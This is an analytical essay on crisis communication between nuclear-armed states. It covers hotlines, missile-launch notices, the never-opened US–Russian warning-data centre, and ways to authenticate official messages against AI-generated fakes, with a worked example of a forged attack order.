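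Openness can also fail to reassure a rival that is worried about something else. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing have written that China and Russia increasingly fear American technology for tracking mobile missile launchers, because it could one day threaten their ability to retaliate. A careful account of how the United States tests its warning software would not reduce that fear, and good test results for the tracking software would give China and Russia more reason to worry.

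## Confidence-building measures on data and crisis messages

A government that trusts its rival's account of its warning system still has to judge particular events in a crisis. If a missile rises from the rival's coast or a recording of the rival's president spreads online, officials have minutes or hours to work out where it came from and what it means. Rival governments have used hotlines and launch notices for this since the Cold War. Now that AI can produce convincing fakes, specialists also want ways to prove who sent a message.

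### Hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link between their leaders in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 such links between governments or alliances, including one between India and Pakistan (1971) and one between the United States and China (1998).

A state that has a hotline may not use it. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. Alberque and colleagues write that India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan, and that it acknowledged the accident at a press conference 48 hours later. Some Pakistani leaders still think the launch was deliberate.

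Calls from Washington to Beijing have also gone unanswered. President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang Zemin after a 2001 incident involving an American reconnaissance plane, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. In February 2023 the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, called his Chinese counterpart after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon, but nobody answered. According to Fortune (2023), China's leaders decide slowly and collectively, so generals cannot talk in real time. The leaders also suspect that Washington uses hotlines to escape the consequences of its own provocations.

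Even an answered hotline call may not reach anyone with the authority to make decisions. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* points out that China's defence minister, Dong Jun, was not a member of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, and so had no real decision-making power.

### Advance notice of launches

Launch notices have a better record. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile or its warheads will land. The two countries send the notices through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow, and each notice stays valid for four days in case of delay.

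The other side can check these details. If a missile rises from the declared area on the declared heading, the warning staff have good reason to treat it as a test. A government could use a notice to disguise an attack, but only until its missiles left the declared path. Software could compare each detection with the notices in seconds, but it would have to keep tracking a missile after finding a match.

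India and Pakistan have had a similar agreement since 2005, which requires at least 72 hours' notice before a five-day launch window. It does not cover cruise missiles, which India fired by accident in 2022 and deliberately in May 2025. It also allows several launches in one window, and Alberque and colleagues note that this can deepen fears of a surprise attack hidden among tests. Each country has complained that the other failed to announce some launches.

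China has no agreement with the United States on advance notice of missile launches. It gave the United States and several other countries 24 hours' notice of a test over the Pacific in September 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. On 6 July 2026 it launched another missile towards the Pacific from a submarine (Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* (2026)). The State Department complained that notice came only a few hours before the launch and contained too little detail.

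In August 2026, 41 governments called on all countries that launch ballistic missiles or space rockets to give at least 24 hours' notice. They asked for the missile's class and the launch window, area and direction, according to the text reproduced in the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). China's ambassador rejected the statement as "political" and said that China's earlier notices had been voluntary and did not bind the country, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026).

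### The joint centre that never opened

A launch notice covers only what the sender plans to do. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to also share what their warning systems detected. They had already tried this on a small scale. Around New Year 2000, when people feared the date change would cause computer failures, 18 Russian military personnel monitored missile launches alongside Americans at a base in Colorado. The experiment worked well, according to the Clinton Presidential Library.

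The permanent Joint Data Exchange Center was to occupy a renovated schoolhouse in Moscow, cost $7 million and be ready by June 2001 (Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000)). Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians would have run it around the clock. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) required each side to report the launches it detected, in near real time if possible. Each report would give the time and place of launch, the general type of missile, its heading, and the expected time and area of impact.

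The centre would have expanded in three phases. In the last, each side would have had to report other countries' launches that might confuse its partner, such as Norway's in 1995. The Russian crews suspected an American missile in that case, so they could not simply have taken an American officer's word for what it was. But the officer would have reported a launch from land in Norway, and the Russians could have compared that location with their own radar track.

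The agreement also limited what reports revealed about the sensors. Reports contained processed data, gave the launch time only to the minute, and did not specify which equipment had made the detection. But a Russian officer therefore could not have told whether an American report was based on data from a satellite, a radar or both.

The project failed for political and practical reasons. The memorandum barred construction until the two sides had agreed on liability for damage, and they also disagreed about taxes and funding. George W. Bush's administration put missile defence first. The two governments kept talking under President Obama, but abandoned the idea after Russia violated a treaty banning some land-based missiles. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists deception, selective implementation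 and changes of course after a change in domestic politics among the common problems of such measures.

### What still works after New START

The 1988 notices do not depend on New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired on 5 February 2026. In August, Russia's Foreign Ministry dismissed the appeal by the 41 governments but said that Russia sends launch notices to the United States on a reciprocal basis, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). The notices are mostly confidential, so outsiders have to rely on such statements and the absence of complaints.

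On the day the treaty expired, the United States and Russia also agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021 (The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree on Need for New Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2026)). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the dialogue lets senior American officers reach their Russian counterparts quickly.

| Arrangement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
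| US–Russian leaders' line | A protected link with video has replaced the 1963 hotline, the Kremlin said in 2024 |
| US–Russian launch notices (1988) | Operating |
| US–Russian military dialogue | Restored in February 2026 |
| US–Chinese military channels | Exist, but with a record of unanswered calls |
| US–Chinese launch notices | No agreement, occasional voluntary notices |
| Russian–Chinese launch notices (2009) | Operating |
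| India–Pakistan launch notices (2005) | Operating, with complaints from both sides |
| Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary notice system | 145 states, without China, Pakistan or North Korea |
| US–Russian joint warning-data centre | Never opened |

The Kremlin's description of the leaders' line comes from the Russian state news agency TASS. TASS later quoted the same spokesman as saying that the Biden administration had hardly used the line.

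Sources disagree about how well the military channels between the United States and China work. In November 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced new military links with Beijing. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, called this a ritual unlikely to have any practical effect. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that by July 2026 a Pentagon official was describing communication between the two militaries as "stronger than it has been in years". Routine contact may well have improved, but the earlier failures happened in crises, and only another crisis would show whether anyone now answers.

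### Marking official messages and synthetic media

None of the arrangements in the table sets out what to do about a fabricated message. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) cites the video in its account of the workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. It also warns of fakes that can hold a conversation, and of a series of fakes released between real events to build a believable false history.

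The workshop's participants proposed that states mark AI-generated material and record where content came from. Governments could use watermarking, in which an AI system hides a pattern in its output that software can detect. They could also attach signed records of origin, like the content credentials that some cameras add.

Watermarks are weaker than digital signatures against a hostile forger, who can use a program that does not add them. Shoker and colleagues report that attackers can remove some image watermarks by compressing the file, and can add watermarks to authentic content, which could make a genuine warning look synthetic. A government that wants people to believe its official statements can sign them on its own, and Shoker and colleagues point out that a state can commit to such methods without waiting for its rivals. A common standard would still help, because the rival needs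 software that can read the signatures and a trusted copy of the public key before the crisis begins.

The workshop also proposed that AI companies exchange datasets and evaluations for testing whether models refuse dangerous requests. Governments could similarly exchange known fakes and tests for detection software. A forger who obtained these fakes could use them to make new ones that the software misses, so states might do better to share test methods and scores rather than the fakes themselves.

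### Four threats to a crisis channel

*Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, deals with the channels themselves. It describes two diplomatic and two technical ways they can fail and proposes remedies.

| Threat | Example | Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared rules for using the line | A US–Russian military line in Syria | Voluntary rules, such as answering at all hours and avoiding threats | Slow talks between states that distrust each other |
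| Use of the line for threats or delay | China's position that communication can improve only after wider security conditions do | The same rules, with regular practice and links to missile-test notices | May expose military activity |
| Impersonation with AI | Fake video calls from the mayor of Kyiv | Biometric checks on the sender and preset message codes | Privacy concerns and incompatible systems |
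| Electromagnetic or cyber attack | Sabotage that cuts communications in a crisis | A hardened network with satellite links and several routes | High cost, and rivals may see it as escalation |

In the Syrian case, Russia used the line to warn American troops to leave a position before an attack, and the Americans replied that they were staying. Russia misread their intentions and attacked anyway, and dozens of Russians were killed or wounded. Technical remedies such as a fingerprint scanner or a hardened network would not have prevented the clash, because both sides knew who was speaking and the messages arrived.

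Biometric checks also vary in security. Steins rates iris scans as highly secure with a low risk of misuse, but voiceprints as only moderately secure with a high risk. Voiceprints are a poor defense against AI that can clone a voice. Rivals may also refuse to give each other their leaders' biometric data. A device could avoid this by checking the sender's biometrics locally and transmitting only a signature, provided the other side trusted the device.

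The preset codes may be more useful than the biometrics. Steins gives "No launch detected" as an example, and states could add one for "this recording is false". A code avoids translation problems and lets a duty officer send a message without drafting a diplomatic text. One model is a 1971 agreement that required Washington and Moscow to notify each other immediately of interference with their missile-warning systems. Governments could add fabricated orders to the list of events that trigger such a message.

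### A fabricated order to attack

Suppose two nuclear-armed countries, A and B, are in a standoff. At 2 p.m. a video on social media shows A's president ordering a missile strike on B in what appears to be a televised address. The video is a fake made by a group unconnected to either government, but B's analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that it is genuine.

| What B checks | Channel | Without the new measures | With them |
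|---|---|---|---|
| Did A sign the video? | The file itself | By 2:03, but A rarely signs videos, so B learns little | By 2:03, and A has promised to sign every address |
| Is A launching or preparing missiles? | B's satellites and radars | Launches almost at once, preparations when a satellite next passes | The same |
| Does A disown the video? | Embassy, or a line between duty centres | By 4:00, through the embassy | By 2:10, with a signed code |
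| Does A's behaviour fit its denial? | B's satellites | A has not named anything to look for | By 2:50, when B sees that the bombers A named are still parked in the open |

The missing signature is informative only because of A's promise. If A signed just 10 per cent of its genuine addresses, most genuine addresses would lack a signature, and a missing one would lower the chance that the video is genuine only from 20 to 18 per cent. If A signed 98 per cent, the chance would fall to 0.5 per cent.

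A's denial is much weaker evidence. A government that had not ordered an attack would deny the video perhaps 99 per cent of the time, but one that had might still deny it 90 per cent of the time to preserve surprise. Without A's promise to sign its addresses, the denial would lower the chance only from 18 to 17 per cent. Signing the denial would prove that it came from A, but not that it was true.

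Leaving the bombers in the open gives B something to check. Suppose 80 per cent of governments with peaceful intentions would agree to do this, but only 5 per cent of those about to attack, because it would expose their aircraft. Seeing the parked bombers would then reduce the chance of an attack from 17 per cent to about 1 per cent. A launch notice works similarly, because it commits the sender to something the other side can observe.

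Authentication is more valuable against a second forgery. The group that made the video might call B's foreign ministry in the cloned voice of A's deputy defence minister and confirm the order. B might treat the call as independent evidence if it had no trusted channel to A. Such a channel would let B's staff end the call and contact A's duty centre themselves.

Proving that the video is fake would only return B's analysts to their earlier estimate of the risk of an attack, which may have been high in a standoff. The analysts in this example also have nearly an hour. If the video appeared during a missile alarm, even the ten-minute reply would take longer than the seven minutes a president has in Blair's schedule. B's staff would have to rely on their sensors and the signature check, and treat the video as unconfirmed.

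### Unsigned truths and silent lines

If the video instead looks like a secret recording of a cabinet meeting, the missing signature leaves the chance at 20 per cent, because A's promise to sign its public addresses does not cover leaks. The denial lowers it to about 19 per cent. Only the observation of A's bombers lowers it much, again to about 1 per cent.

Real leaks do not carry official signatures, so software that discarded all unsigned material would throw away some of the most important warnings. A fast procedure for disowning fakes would also help a government disown a genuine recording. B should therefore record the denial beside the video and keep looking for other evidence.

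Silence is also ambiguous. If A's duty centre does not reply by 2:10, A may be hiding something, its officials may be waiting for permission, or an attacker may have cut the line. Regular test messages, such as the daily exchanges between the American and Russian risk-reduction centres, would at least show B that the line worked that morning. The two sides could also agree to let duty officers send "message received, checking" without senior approval. This might suit China's system better than a call between ministers, because no general would have to negotiate on the spot.

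Crisis lines that each connect only two countries have another weakness. Shoker and colleagues point out that with three major military powers, one might exploit crisis messages between the other two. If the forged video came from a third state, A and B would both want to ask that state about it. In a paper on CATALINK, a proposed crisis channel, the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) notes that the 1973 agreement between Washington and Moscow already provided for "urgent consultations" when relations with other countries risked nuclear conflict.

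### Data that exposes the sensor

Rivals have shared detailed technical data before. The 1991 START treaty gave the United States and Russia access to telemetry, the measurements that a missile broadcasts during a test flight, such as its speed and acceleration. It also restricted encryption and other ways of obscuring the signal. The treaty expired in December 2009. New START, signed in 2010, provided for a much narrower exchange, covering at most five launches a year.

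Telemetry describes the sender's missile, whereas warning data also reveals what the sender's sensors can see. A country sharing warning data through a joint centre could launch a small rocket on an unusual path and wait to see whether its partner reported it. A missing report might reveal a gap in coverage, and a late one might show how long the sensors needed to detect the launch. The partner could hide its detection time by delaying every report by a fixed time, but even a two-minute delay would matter in a missile alarm.

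Shared data can also help a rival deceive. If B gave A the recordings it uses to train its launch detector, A could look for a kind of launch missing from them. Recordings of false alarms, such as sunlight on clouds, would be safer to share than recordings of real launches, but A might still learn what B's detector tends to dismiss and disguise a missile to resemble it.

Governments could answer specific questions instead of sharing a continuous feed. In the example, A might ask B's duty officer whether B's satellites had detected a launch at a given time and place, and the officer would reply yes, no or unable to say. A would learn less about B's sensors this way. But A could still probe B's coverage by asking many questions, so the two sides would need to limit questions to events serious enough to alarm one of them.
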